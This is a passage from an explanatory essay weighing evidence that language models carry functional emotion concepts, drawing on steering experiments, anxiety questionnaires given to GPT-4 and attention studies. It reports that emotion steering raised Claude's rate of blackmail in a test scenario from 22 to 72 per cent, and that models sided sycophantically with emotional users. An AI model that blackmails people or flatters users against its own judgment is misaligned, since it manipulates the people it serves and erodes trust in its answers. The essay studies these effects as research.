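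In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?*, Nicole Rust argues that such effects justify speaking of emotion in a functional sense, as people speak of a laptop's memory without thinking it remembers the way they do. She suggests that the "desperate" pattern can also be useful, citing the session in which Claude ran low on tokens and decided to work more efficiently. The steering experiments support her claim that the pattern affects behaviour, but nobody changed the pattern in that session to test whether Claude would have worked as efficiently without it.

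Steering has also worked in models outside Anthropic, though sometimes crudely. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* shifted a model along a direction from joy to anger, and three raters who did not know which texts were which all recognized the intended change of tone. The joyful texts were fluent, but the angry ones broke down into garbled profanity. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, steered valence, arousal and the sense of being in control in Qwen3-8B. They report that performance did not simply rise or fall as these states grew stronger, and they compare this pattern to people doing best at moderate arousal. But any large change to a model's activations can impair its performance, so one would have to compare the emotional directions with unrelated ones of the same size to know whether the resemblance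 to people is meaningful.

### Anxiety from a prompt

Without steering, an emotion concept has to become active through the text, and psychologists have tried to measure the result with questionnaires written for people. In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 a standard questionnaire about present anxiety, scored from 20 to 80. GPT-4 scored about 31 at first and about 68 after reading accounts of traumatic events. After it had also read mindfulness exercises, the score fell to about 44, still well above its starting score.

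The scores show that a distressing text changes how GPT-4 answers questions about its feelings. But a model continuing a conversation about a violent attack will assign a higher probability to anxious answers than to calm ones, whether or not any other part of its processing has changed, and the questionnaire alone cannot show whether it has. The same limit applies to the mindfulness exercises, which are also just text, written in a calm tone.

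GPT-4 was released in March 2023, and much more capable models have since replaced it. The University of Zurich, where several of the researchers work, said in its announcement that the results might not apply to other models or to longer conversations.

Newer work examines decisions instead of questionnaire answers. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Seven models first judged each post independently, then replied to the user who had supposedly written it. When the user also described an emotional state, all seven models became more likely to say the user was not in the wrong after having judged the opposite. Negative emotions had a slightly larger effect than positive ones, and Claude and Llama changed least.

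This is better evidence that an emotional prompt has consequences, because the verdict changed. But the emotion was the user's, and politeness alone might lead a model to side with an upset person, without any emotion concept being active for the assistant. In Claude, adding the "loving" vector did make the model agree with users more. When a user claimed to paint disasters before they happened, the steered model's reply called this a gift, while the unsteered model's reply suggested coincidence. Researchers would have to measure the same vector while a model judges the quarrels to find out whether it contributes to those verdicts.

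### Whether emotion reorganizes processing

Goldenberg and Gross are not convinced by the steering results. They argue that an emotion changes how an animal processes everything else. Fear narrows attention to the threat, speeds up decisions about it and improves memory for frightening things, while pleasant emotions broaden attention. These changes last long enough to shape a whole episode. In Claude, they write, every pass through the network has the same fixed structure, so an emotion vector affects the output only as any other feature of the context does.

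They also say they would be persuaded by changes in attention, in processing speed, and in the type and likelihood of responses. The steering experiments already seem to show the last of these. Steering raised the rate of blackmail from 22 to 72 per cent of runs, and in some of the steered runs the model's reasoning became frantic before it acted. However, the state lasted because the researchers kept adding the vector throughout the test, not because the model sustained it.

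Processing speed is harder to compare. A standard language model does roughly the same calculation for every token, so it cannot decide faster as a frightened animal can. But a model that reasons in writing can use fewer or more tokens to reach its answer. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the "unsettled" and "hysterical" vectors were active in training transcripts where the model kept rechecking its work, in one case after it had given its final answer. The vectors may have prolonged the checking, or may only have reflected what the model was writing about.

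Goldenberg and Gross are on weaker ground with attention. The network's structure is fixed, but the way it distributes attention is not. For tokens i and j with activations hᵢ and hⱼ, and leaving out a rescaling step, the attention that token i pays to token j is

Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ), where sᵢⱼ = (W_Q hᵢ) · (W_K hⱼ) / √d

W_Q and W_K are fixed tables of numbers that turn activations into queries and keys, and d is the length of a key. If an emotion vector v becomes part of the activations at token i, the score for token j changes by

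(W_Q v) · (W_K hⱼ) / √d

This change generally differs for each token j, so the emotion can draw attention towards some words and away from others. Suppose the woman's next word would otherwise pay equal attention to "panel" and "car park" and to nothing else. If nervousness raises the score for "panel" by 1 and leaves the other unchanged, the share of attention on "panel" rises from 50 to 73 per cent. The fixed structure therefore does not rule out a narrowing of attention. Only measurement can show whether real emotion vectors have this effect and how large it is.

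Two studies come close to doing so. Bollepally and colleagues found that while Llama-3.2-3B wrote replies to emotional messages, the emotion-related tokens in a message received 1.89 times as much attention per token as the other tokens. The difference was most pronounced in layers 10 to 15, roughly where the model's activations contained the most information about the emotion. This shows that the model attends to emotional words, but not that an active emotion changes how it attends to everything else. The researchers also point out that attention does not prove those words influenced the reply.

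Reichman, Avsian and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion is Not Just a Label*, asked LLaMA-3.1-8B factual questions about passages with different emotional tones. It answered 48 per cent of the questions correctly for neutral passages, 34 per cent for fearful ones and 31 per cent for angry ones. A program given only statistics about the model's attention identified the tone of a passage with 86 per cent accuracy. Attention spread widely over exciting and angry passages and concentrated on nearby words in sad and disgusted ones, while fearful passages fell in between.

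The model's wide attention for excitement fits what Goldenberg and Gross say about pleasant emotions, but its attention did not clearly narrow for fear. The comparison is also indirect because angry and sad passages use different words and sentences, which could affect attention even without an emotion concept. A fairer test would keep the passage the same, add a fear vector to the activations, and compare the effect with that of adding an unrelated vector of the same size. If the fear vector concentrated attention on the threatening words, and the effect continued over neutral text after the researchers stopped adding the vector, the result would be much closer to what happens in a frightened animal.

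Goldenberg and Gross could not easily dismiss such a result on the grounds that a model has no body. They do not require bodily arousal or conscious feeling for emotion, and they accept that a group of people can be collectively afraid when a threat narrows its attention and speeds up its decisions.
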